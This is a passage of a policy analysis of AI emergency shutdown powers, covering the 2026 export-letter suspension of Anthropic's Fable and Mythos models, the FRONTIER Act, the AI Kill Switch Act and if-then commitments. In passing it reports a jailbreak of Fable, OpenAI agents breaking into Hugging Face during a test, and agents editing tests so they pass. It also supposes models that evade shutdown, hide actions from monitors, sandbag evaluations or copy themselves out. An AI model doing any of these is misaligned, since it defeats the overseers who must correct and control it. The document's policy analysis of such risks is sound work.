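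SB 53 has yet to produce any statistics. The emergency office must publish an anonymized summary each year, with the first due January 1, 2027. SB 53 covers the same four kinds of incident as the federal bill but, unlike that bill, counts unauthorized access to model weights and loss of control only if they cause death or bodily injury. A low number of incidents would therefore not mean that developers had kept control of their models. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it to California only if it fell under another heading, such as deception that materially increased catastrophic risk.

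## How would standby emergency powers work?

A standby power would let an official order a model switched off after its developer had lost control of it. An office that only receives reports could learn of the loss of control but could not make anyone switch the model off. To create a standby power, Congress would have to decide who holds it, what triggers it, what the holder may order, how long an order lasts and who can overturn it.

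Two of the House bills from July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act (in section 8), would create standby powers, and they differ on nearly all of these points. Both came six weeks after the government tried to restrict a frontier model without a law written for that purpose.

### A shutdown by export license

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company by letter to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that the letter gave no details of the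 security concern. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could jailbreak Fable, meaning get around its safeguards. They had induced the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the view of David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit. Tech Policy Press mentions a third account, from a single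 source, that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody in government raised this concern with the company.

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs an export license for a particular transaction. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a license when an item might reach military-intelligence users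 in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Neither ground fits the order well. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from everywhere. Using a model over the internet also probably does not count as an export, because the weights never leave the developer's servers. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests most members thought the law did not already cover it.

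Commerce's best reply may be that access eventually gives away the technology, because a rival can "distill" a model by training its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, since the same regulations exempt compiled software that a patient engineer could take apart. On June 23 one of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

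On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let an approved list of organizations use Mythos 5 again, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he dropped the license requirement for both models, ending a standoff that Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) puts at 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company had also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and computing power to run its own tests.

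The government acted three days after the release, and both models were off within hours of the letter. But Anthropic cooperated, and the models ran only on servers that it or its partners controlled, so this is limited evidence that the government does not need a new power. The complete shutdown was also somewhat accidental, since Anthropic could have gone on serving Americans if it had been able to check nationality. Export law is even less useful against a model that American staff are using inside an American company.

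The process was also poor. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee that no other department had reviewed the letter or was required to (S&P Global, July 2026). He said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and pointed to CAISI as the office that does such evaluations, though according to Transformer, CAISI had little say. At the same hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was increasingly making policy through private letters to single companies.

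Companies may now comply with government requests largely to avoid another letter. OpenAI initially limited its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners that June at officials' request, without an order. Kessler told the committee that companies know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take the voluntary route. Anthropic has said it wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process with clear rules and a technical basis.

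### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would give a power of this kind to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have to consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security but would not need the Under Secretary's agreement. The power would cover the same developers as the bill's incident-reporting duty.

An "imminent catastrophic risk" from a model's development, deployment or internal use would trigger the powers. The harm threshold is the same as in the bill's reporting rules (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage), but here a foreseeable and material risk of that harm is enough. The risk must come from the model helping someone make a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

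The requirement that a risk be "imminent" may be less strict than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". On a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the deaths could be a year away. A developer would argue that Congress must have meant that the harm itself has to be close. The difference matters a good deal for loss of control, because a model might show that it can evade its developer long before it does any damage.

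An order would go through these steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The Secretary must then warn the developer and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too close for that. In that case the Secretary must explain the decision in writing and offer the chance to fix the problem promptly afterwards.
2. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days.
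3. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and reach a decision within 30 days of the request, and must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
4. To keep the restrictions in place, the Secretary makes a written finding that sets out the facts and reasons, and issues a final order, which lasts 90 days.
5. The Secretary may renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time. The bill does not limit the number of renewals, but each one needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

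The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional order is in force, and only after deciding any hearing request. If a developer asks for a hearing on day 10 and the Secretary rules on the request on day 40, the Secretary has five days left to issue a final order. If the Secretary has not ruled by day 45, the provisional order lapses, and a second one needs materially different facts. A slow department would therefore lose its power over the model, perhaps while the model was still dangerous.

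Orders can be narrow. The Secretary may restrict particular users, uses or means of access, or allow a model to run only with specified safeguards. An order normally still applies after the model is fine-tuned or merged with other models, and extends to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. Each order must state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them. A developer that thinks it has met them can apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

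The evidence requirements are looser than they look. Before making a written finding, the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment using any relevant methods the department has published. But section 8 does not require the department to publish any methods, so a Secretary could avoid writing assessments by not publishing any. The Secretary also appoints the officer who conducts the hearing.

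Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until the Secretary issued a final one. After that, the federal district court in Washington, D.C., could set the order aside if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, and either side could appeal to the D.C. Circuit. Filing a suit would not pause the order. A model could therefore be off for more than six weeks before a court considered the evidence.

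The June shutdown would have ended well within that period. If Lutnick had used section 8, Anthropic would probably not have reached a court either, but it would have been told the preliminary basis for the order and what it had to do to end it. The bill would also have required copies to go to four congressional committees, the House and Senate commerce and judiciary panels, within three days. The public might still have received no official notice, since Commerce must publish final orders but not provisional ones.

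It is less clear that Lutnick could have justified such an order. The weapons part of the definition covers only assistance that is "not publicly available", so Anthropic would have argued that anyone could get the same help from GPT-5.5. Commerce could have replied that the bill excludes public information only when it is available from a source other than an AI model.

A developer that violates an order can be fined up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. That might not deter a company worth roughly $1 trillion, the valuation of Anthropic given in Bove (2026), *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. But anyone who willfully violates an order, or directs someone else to, could also go to prison for up to 10 years.

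Section 8 would also take power away from the government, because it would be the only way any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other restriction imposed on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to block it. Whether Congress can limit a President in this way is partly a constitutional question.

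The exclusivity clause might not have stopped the June letter, because whether the clause applies depends on the government's reasons. Lutnick's stated concern was that the models might reach foreign military-intelligence services, and he could have insisted that this was an ordinary export matter. Anthropic would then have had to show that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason. If Congress wants to end improvised shutdowns, it could make the clause cover any restriction based on what a model can do.

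### The AI Kill Switch Act

An order to shut down a model is useless if the developer cannot carry it out. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, addresses this before it turns to emergency powers. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) notes that developers currently have no legal duty to keep a working means of intervention.

The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, would have 90 days from enactment to write rules requiring certain companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The rules would apply to companies that sell access to a model through a hosted service or similar channel and earn at least $500 million a year from it, if the computing power used to develop the model would cost more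 than $100 million at market prices. Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

The bill also tells the Secretary to consider requiring gentler measures, for use when credible evidence suggests that an incident may happen. A company might slow a model down, limit its computing power, disable one of its abilities, or move whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. Anthropic already does something similar on a small scale. When Fable's filter blocks a request, a less capable model answers it. Such options matter because hospitals or power companies may come to rely on a model, and the Secretary must consider the risk that an intervention would disrupt critical infrastructure.

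The emergency power itself has a different trigger. The Secretary may issue an order only after determining, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" has already occurred. There are four kinds:

- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- unintended conduct by a model causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
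- a model conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Powers that depend on an incident could still take effect before any harm occurs, because only one of these categories requires harm. For example, a model that hides its actions from a monitor has caused a covered incident even if nothing else happens.

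The loss-of-control category is so broad that it barely limits the Secretary. A coding agent that edits a test to make it pass, instead of fixing the bug, is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. Agents do this often enough that Homeland Security might be able to find a covered incident at any large developer in any month. The main limit is that the Secretary's order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. Congress could narrow the category by also requiring that the developer cannot reliably stop or correct the model, which is the second half of the usual definition.

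In another respect the trigger is too narrow. None of the four kinds counts if it occurs in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The exclusion makes sense for a model that misbehaves in an isolated laboratory exercise, but the Hugging Face attack also began in a structured test. It is also unclear how far the bill applies to internal models, since it covers companies based on what they sell to others.

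The sponsors also presented the bill as a response to the Anthropic episode, but the Secretary of Homeland Security would have had no clear covered incident to name as a basis for acting. The evidence against Fable was a jailbreak that researchers had found. The model had not resisted a shutdown or hidden anything, and nobody had reported any deaths or damage.

Once the Secretary issues an order, the company must carry it out, preserve the model's weights and activity records, and notify users where it can. Homeland Security then checks compliance by audit or inspection. Requiring the records to be kept is sensible because a company rushing to delete a dangerous model could also destroy the best evidence of what went wrong.

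The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not respond within five days, the request is denied. The company can also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order, and could do so on the first day, much sooner than under the FRONTIER Act. An order has no expiry date, and the bill sets no conditions for lifting one. The Secretary must report to Congress on the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the report.

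| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA's director |
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | A covered incident that has already occurred |
| Developers covered | Any with a model above 10^26 operations | Sellers of access to very costly models, with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from them |
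| Internal models | Covered | Unclear |
| Length of order | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | No limit |
| Appeal to the Secretary | Request within 10 days, decision within 30 | Petition within 48 hours, decision within 5 days |
| Court review | After a final order | From the first day |
| Maximum penalty for defying an order | $10 million per violation per day; prison if willful | $20 million per day |
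| Standing duty to be able to shut down | None | Yes |

The bills would work badly together as written, though one added sentence would fix this. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause prevents any other law from authorizing a restriction based on imminent catastrophic risk unless that law expressly refers to section 8, and the Kill Switch Act does not. If Congress passed both, Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a minor incident, but a developer could challenge its authority when the danger was greatest.

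A better combination would take the shutdown duty from the Kill Switch Act and the time limits and written findings from the FRONTIER Act. Ted Lieu, the Kill Switch Act's lead sponsor, may have some influence over this. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu is the new chair of the House Democratic caucus and wants shutdown powers passed before this Congress ends.

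Both powers act on companies, which is a weakness. If a model had copied itself to computers its developer did not control, the developer could comply fully with an order and the copy would keep running. Copies that the public had downloaded of a model with open weights would also keep running. A FRONTIER Act order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them, but not an unconnected person who already has a copy.

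### Should a capability trigger the power?

Both bills contain numerical thresholds, but these only determine which developers the law covers. Neither power becomes available simply because a model reaches a particular level of ability. A dangerous ability could help the Commerce Secretary justify a finding of imminent catastrophic risk, but the Secretary would still have to connect it to a foreseeable disaster.

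A power activated by a capability threshold would start earlier. Suppose Congress set the threshold at a model's ability to copy its own weights to an outside server and keep running there, and named an office to test for it. If a model showed this ability in testing, the Secretary could immediately order its developer to keep it off any machine with internet access. Under section 8, the Secretary would first need to find a material risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. Under the Kill Switch Act, a test result could not trigger an order at all.

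The export regulations already include a holding category that could serve a similar purpose. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control in that category. This would improve on private letters because every developer would know which models needed a license, but it would have the same trouble with remote access and could not cover purely domestic use.

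Congress would also have to decide whether crossing a threshold lets an official choose whether to act or triggers a restriction automatically. An automatic restriction would start by law as soon as the stated fact is established. Both 2026 bills are discretionary, since each provides that the Secretary "may" issue an order. The only automatic part of section 8 is the expiry of its orders.

The June episode is a fairly good argument for an automatic trigger. Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable cyber abilities. The administration was already in a separate fight with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and the Defense Secretary publicly celebrated the order. The overlap may have been a coincidence, but a rule that applied to every model with the same test result would have left less room for suspicion.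 It would also protect the public from officials who spare a company they like.

The same episode also shows how badly an automatic rule could go wrong. If the law had required a shutdown whenever a model could do what Amazon's researchers got Fable to do, it would have applied to every model Anthropic tried, including the far weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, according to the company's tests. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it illustrates the risk of setting a threshold in a hurry. There was no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak, and Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google only after the shutdown.

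Automatic triggers also give developers a reason to avoid the test, or to train a model to do poorly on it. These triggers do not entirely remove discretion, because somebody has to run the test and certify the result. Accurate measurement of such abilities therefore matters much more for an automatic power than for a discretionary one, where an official can disregard a result that makes no sense.

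For loss of control, the worst failure of a discretionary power would probably be that nobody uses it. A Secretary who shuts down a popular model will quickly face objections from its users, its investors and perhaps the President, while the danger may still look hypothetical. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by requiring the licensed organizations that assess the largest developers to refer any imminent catastrophic risk they find to the Secretary within 72 hours. But the Secretary has no deadline to respond.

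Congress could require a decision without dictating the outcome. After a referral, or after a model crossed a capability threshold, the Secretary would have 72 hours either to issue an order or to send Congress written reasons for not issuing one. A false alarm would then take the government a few days of work and burden the developer very little.

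## How can if-then commitments be written into law?

An if-then law sets the safeguards in advance, so officials don't have to work them out during an emergency. The idea began as a way for companies to bind themselves. Holden Karnofsky's 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes it in detail. Karnofsky worked on the idea with METR in 2023 and has since joined Anthropic.

### Tripwire, safeguard, delay

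An if-then commitment specifies a tripwire, which is an ability that would make a model much more dangerous, and the safeguards a developer must have in place for any model with that ability. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer promises to delay deployment, further development or both until they are, and without that promise the commitment would have little force.

In Karnofsky's main example, a model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance (more than 10%, say) of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. This person has a college education, about $50,000 and six months to spare, but no deep expertise. Once a model crosses the tripwire, its developer may offer it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice. The developer must also store the weights so securely that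 terrorists are highly unlikely to steal them. A developer that can't do both should not deploy the model, or even keep it.

People can accept an if-then commitment even if they disagree about when, or whether, AI will gain the ability that triggers it. Those who expect the ability next year also expect the safeguards next year, and those who think it will never arrive expect to pay only for some testing. Karnofsky also recommends a buffer, with safeguards starting when a model seems to be getting close to the line, because tests can't show exactly where the line is.

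The tripwire in a commitment for loss of control might be the ability to break into well-defended servers without human help. Once a model had that ability, the developer could run it as an agent only on computers cut off from the internet, with somebody on duty who could stop it. If the developer had not built such a setup, it would have to keep the model off.

If-then commitments are harder to write for loss of control than for misuse. A model that could advise a terrorist is fairly safe while it stays inside the company, but a model that could break out is dangerous as soon as its developer runs it, even to test whether it has crossed the tripwire. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during a test of hacking ability. A loss-of-control commitment therefore has to cover training and internal use, and it has to require safeguards before the developer tests whether the model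 needs them.

An if-then law would miss some cases entirely. Karnofsky concedes that if-then commitments suit rare catastrophes better than harms that build up over many small incidents. Anthropic's mistaken visa applications needed no dangerous ability, since any agent that can fill in a web form could have filed them. No sensible tripwire would have caught them, though a reporting office could learn from such a case.

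### Four degrees of legal force

A legislature can put an if-then commitment into law in at least four ways, each of which takes another decision away from the developer:

1. The developer must publish a frontier AI framework, its written protocol for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, but the law does not punish it for ignoring the document.
2. The developer must also follow the framework it published.
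3. An agency sets minimum contents for the framework.
4. The statute itself states the thresholds and the safeguards.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its own frontier AI framework. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a company that "fails to comply with" its framework. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including its capability thresholds and the mitigations it applies, but the state does not judge whether the thresholds are adequate. A California Assembly committee analysis called this "a very light-touch approach".

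Committee amendments to SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to another California Assembly analysis, but the final law does not. Without this better way to check compliance, the attorney general will probably depend a good deal on employees, whom the law protects if they report violations.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same three verbs. It goes slightly further by requiring a framework that "describes in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may write rules to implement the act and add reporting or publication requirements. These powers probably do not let the office tell a company where to set its thresholds.

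The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed would have let the attorney general seek a court order blocking the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to *Simple summary of AI Safety laws* (Miller, Matilda and PauseAI UK, 2026). The governor negotiated an amendment and signed it on March 27, 2026, as the law firm Wiley reports in its alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended section on violations provides only for fines. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendment also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

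The European Union comes closest to requiring if-then commitments. Its AI Act is binding, and developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code, a developer must divide each major risk into tiers, justify them, and list the mitigations it would need "once each systemic risk tier is reached". It must also estimate when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. The developer chooses the tiers, but it must notify the EU's AI Office of its framework, and the framework must be "state-of-the-art", which gives officials some grounds to object to a weak one.

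The EU can also take stronger action against a company that doesn't comply. Miller and colleagues put the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of turnover. The Commission's enforcement powers, which include recalling models, began on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require developers to follow their own frameworks and have an agency set the minimum contents. Section 4 uses the familiar wording "write, implement, comply with", and section 3 gives the Under Secretary 180 days to issue "minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks". An outside auditor would check each year whether the developer had substantially complied. For the very largest developers, licensed organizations would also judge at least every six months whether the framework was adequate, meaning that a model's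 expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That test is so broad that two competent assessors could easily reach opposite answers about the same model.

Section 4 may also contain a drafting error. SB 53 requires a framework to cover "applying mitigations" when an assessment finds a dangerous ability. The FRONTIER Act's list covers setting thresholds, assessing models against them and reviewing "such mitigation", but not applying it. The bill's general definition of a framework does mention mitigation, so a company could not leave the subject out, but it could set detailed thresholds and say very little about what it would do when a model crossed them. The list also omits SB 53's item on models that get around oversight during internal use, the item most relevant to loss of control. The Under Secretary could probably restore both items by regulation, but it would be safer for Congress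 to do it.

| Law | Operative words | Legal force | Who chooses the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | "write, implement, comply with" | Developer must follow its own framework | Developer |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same, plus "describes in detail" | Developer must follow its own framework | Developer |
| EU Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with a binding law | "description and justification" of risk criteria | Code sets minimum contents | Developer, which must justify its choices |
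| FRONTIER Act, a bill | "minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks" | Agency sets minimum contents | Developer, subject to the agency's requirements |

None of these texts states a capability threshold. Their numbers only settle who is covered.

### What would a statutory threshold look like?

The containment language that Suhas Subramanyam wants to add to the FRONTIER Act would be a natural place for a loss-of-control threshold. A short clause, with CAISI as "the Center", might read:

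> (a) A developer shall run the Center's intrusion test on a frontier model, under the safeguards in (c), before first running the model as an agent and every 60 days while training it.
>
> (b) A model crosses the threshold if, without human help, it breaks into any of the test's defended systems in at least one of 20 attempts.
>
> (c) A developer may run a model that has crossed the threshold only if (1) the model has no direct or indirect connection to the internet, or an outside team has confirmed that the developer's controls stop the model's intrusion attempts; and (2) a person with authority to shut the model down is on duty.
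>
> (d) The Center may change the test, threshold or safeguards by regulation. A change that weakens them requires 60 days' public notice. A change that strengthens them may take effect at once, but lapses after 180 days unless the Center has taken public comment and confirmed it.

The clause requires the developer to run a test that the government wrote. CAISI could run it instead, but its small budget would make it hard to visit every developer every 60 days. Developers have the staff to run the test, but they also have a reason not to try very hard. Congress could let CAISI repeat any test without warning, or give the job to the outside organizations that the FRONTIER Act would license.

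The clause also doesn't specify how different a model must be to count as new. A developer may produce hundreds of versions of one model, and testing each one would be unreasonable. METR's free template for company frameworks includes a section on "safely derived models" for this sort of problem. A statute would need a similar provision, because a small amount of extra training can sometimes add a dangerous ability.

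Counting one success in 20 attempts as crossing the threshold is a strict standard, chosen to give the buffer that Karnofsky recommends. It would probably catch some models that pose little danger. Requiring ten successes would catch fewer of those, but might let a developer run a model that breaks out in a third of its attempts. Either standard depends on the test reliably measuring a model's ability to break out.

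The clause also restricts models based on what they can do, regardless of what they are inclined to do. The drawback is that a model that could break into servers but never tries would face the same restrictions as a reckless one. However, if the law required evidence of bad inclinations, the restrictions would often take effect only after an incident, which is roughly how the AI Kill Switch Act works.

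The two alternatives in (c)(1) are there because a flat ban on internet access would outlaw most useful agents. A company could still sell a highly capable agent to the public if outsiders had confirmed that its controls worked. It could not switch off many of the controls while leaving the model a way out, as OpenAI did in July.

The words "or indirect" matter because OpenAI's sandboxes were connected to the internet only through the package server. Under the clause, that connection would have been unlawful from the start unless an outside team had checked the controls. The clause would also have taken a decision away from the on-call staff who saw no need to stop the run in June. But OpenAI might still have believed in good faith that the server was harmless, so a clause like this works only if someone looks for connections the developer has forgotten.

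**How is the law amended?** If Congress wrote the numbers into the statute and gave no agency the power to change them, a bad number could last for years. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to some of the law's definitions every year, but the legislature has to enact them, which can be slow. The chairs who led the drafting of the European Commission's chapter suggested reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates only in "very rare and exceptional cases".

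A worse problem with the FRONTIER Act is that the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending that determine coverage, but could not lower them. If a new training method produced a dangerous model with less computing power, the agency could not extend the law to cover it. The model clause instead makes it slower to loosen the rules than to tighten them, because developers will usually know about a proposed change before the public does and have more money to spend on influencing it.

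### Companies keep changing their thresholds

A law that enforces whatever commitments a company has written for itself works only as long as the company doesn't weaken them. In 2024, Karnofsky found that three leading developers had made fairly serious promises to restrict deployment or development. OpenAI would not deploy a model whose risk remained "high" after safeguards, and would stop developing one whose risk remained "critical". Anthropic would pause deployment and development as needed to keep its commitments. Google DeepMind said it would pause or add further protections if a model reached a threshold before the mitigations were ready, but had not yet decided which mitigations each threshold would require.

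All three have revised their documents since then. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped its two lower risk levels, stopped tracking persuasion as a separate danger, and reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In May 2025, about a week before Anthropic first applied its stronger "ASL-3" protections to a model, the company narrowed the security part of those protections so that it no longer had to stop certain insiders from stealing weights. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause when safeguards lagged behind. Under its new policy, it would delay development if it thought both that it was leading the field and the risk of catastrophe was significant.

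Not every change weakened a company's commitments. Google DeepMind's 2025 revisions matched recommended levels of security to particular abilities and paid more attention to models that might resist human control. Companies should also be able to correct a threshold that turns out to be badly chosen. OpenAI's exception for reckless rivals has a precedent in Karnofsky's suggestion that early voluntary commitments contain "escape clauses" of roughly this kind. But Anthropic narrowed its security standard just as the standard was about to apply, when a binding promise would have been most useful.

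Anthropic now also publishes goals that are easier to revise than thresholds. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a February 2026 goal of finding jailbreaks with an internal method at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty program combined. The company met this goal in October, ahead of its January 2027 target. The goal would still have made a poor legal duty. Anthropic had said it had only "moderate confidence" of reaching it, and companies would soon set easier goals if a law fined them for missing ones like this.

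Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would prevent a company from weakening its framework. Each lets a developer make a material change if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The FRONTIER Act would do much the same, although the agency's minimum requirements could rule out the worst changes. A company about to cross its own threshold could therefore change the threshold, release the model the next day and wait weeks to explain the change, without ever violating its framework.

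Legal enforcement may also lead companies to make their frameworks vaguer, or to split them into a binding document and a voluntary one. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. A cautious company has good reason to do this, but the public may still assume that the law enforces the voluntary policy.

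Congress could fix the timing problem by holding each model to the framework in force when its training began, unless the newer version is stricter. A developer could still lower its standards for the next model, but it would have to do so publicly and well before it knew exactly what that model could do. A minimum standard set by an agency would need to include some promise to delay, because that is the part companies have been most willing to drop.

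Companies do sometimes delay releases anyway. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The delay is six weeks long, but chief executive Dario Amodei said it could go on longer "if we are not satisfied" with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company had been facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates, and its shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

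This looks a lot like the last step of an if-then commitment, except that the company alone decides what would satisfy it. Amodei (2026) seems to see the limits of that, writing in the accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the danger of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. A six-week delay is also easier to bear if competitors must delay too, which only a law can guarantee.

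Anthropic has begun to doubt that rules about individual models are enough. In its October roadmap, it raised the possibility that policies on dangerous deployments also need to address the pace of development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). An if-then law assumes that developers have time to build the safeguard after the first warning and before the dangerous model arrives. If new models arrive too quickly for that, developers will either have to keep delaying them or, more likely, ask for the rule to change.

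### Is it too early to fix commitments in law?

Some of the strongest supporters of if-then commitments have opposed writing specific ones into law. In 2024 Karnofsky thought it "likely too early to prescribe adherence to specific if-then commitments". The first company policies were less than a year old, and he expected that many existing tests and mitigations could look ill-conceived after another year or two. Transformer took a similar view during the debate over SB 1047, the stricter California bill that the governor vetoed that year. It argued that governments should make companies write and keep commitments, but that nobody yet knew enough about which abilities to look for, how to test for them or how to reduce the danger.

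A bad threshold can do more harm than none, because it may force companies to spend their safety budgets on the wrong problem and can give officials an excuse to ignore a danger just below the line. This field is still immature. Nobody could settle the Fable dispute, for example, because there was no agreed scale for jailbreaks.

The main argument for acting sooner is that laws take a long time. Transformer warned that if legislators wait for a model to cross a tripwire and then need another 24 months, they may be too late. The 24-month estimate looks about right. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and it takes effect 18 months later, not counting the time spent writing it. The FRONTIER Act's framework duty would begin a year after enactment. By comparison, OpenAI's agents took two months to go from leaving notes on a package server to breaking into another company.

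Karnofsky also thought that practices might be mature enough for formal standards, and then for regulation, "as soon as two or so years" after he wrote, which is about now. Parts of them are mature enough, as large developers have published frameworks, California enforces them, and the EU has a template for their contents. Agreement on the thresholds themselves has progressed more slowly.

Some advocates of a pause in AI development go further and argue for *retroactive* if-then commitments. They argue that a careful person writing such commitments in 2020 would have included a pause if models deceived people or pretended to share their developers' goals. Models have since done these things, or come close, and development went on. These advocates say companies should therefore act as if they had made those commitments, and pause until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and companies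 have put them in place. On this view, a model that looks potentially dangerous is enough to justify a pause, and it hardly matters whether the model has definitely crossed a line.

Imagining the 2020 list is a good reminder of how quickly people get used to behavior that would once have alarmed them, but it is a weaker guide to legislation. The people imagining the list know what models went on to do, while someone writing it in 2020 might have filled half of it with abilities that turned out to be harmless. The first models to deceive anyone were also capable of very little damage. The proposed response includes no fixed safeguard, so the pause would last until researchers agreed, and they might never agree.

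The promises companies made in 2023 and 2024 are a fairer test, because companies wrote them without knowing what would happen. The record is mixed. Anthropic applied stronger protections in 2025, when it could no longer rule out that a model had reached the relevant threshold, but it narrowed them first and later withdrew its broader promise to pause. This gives some support to the view that companies pass thresholds without responding as promised. It also suggests that the problem is at least as much enforcement as knowledge.

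In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Penn State law professor Skladany proposes getting around the dispute by passing laws now that change automatically as AI develops. Some would have hard triggers. For instance, a law might ban training data about human psychological weaknesses once models reach a set benchmark. Others would use sliding scales, so that requirements grow with a model's power and don't jump suddenly between a score of 49 and a score of 50. Few of the rules would apply at first, and developers would know in advance what later rules would require. Skladany thinks voluntary if-then commitments are insufficient because they don't cover every developer, carry no penalties, and let private companies decide a public question.

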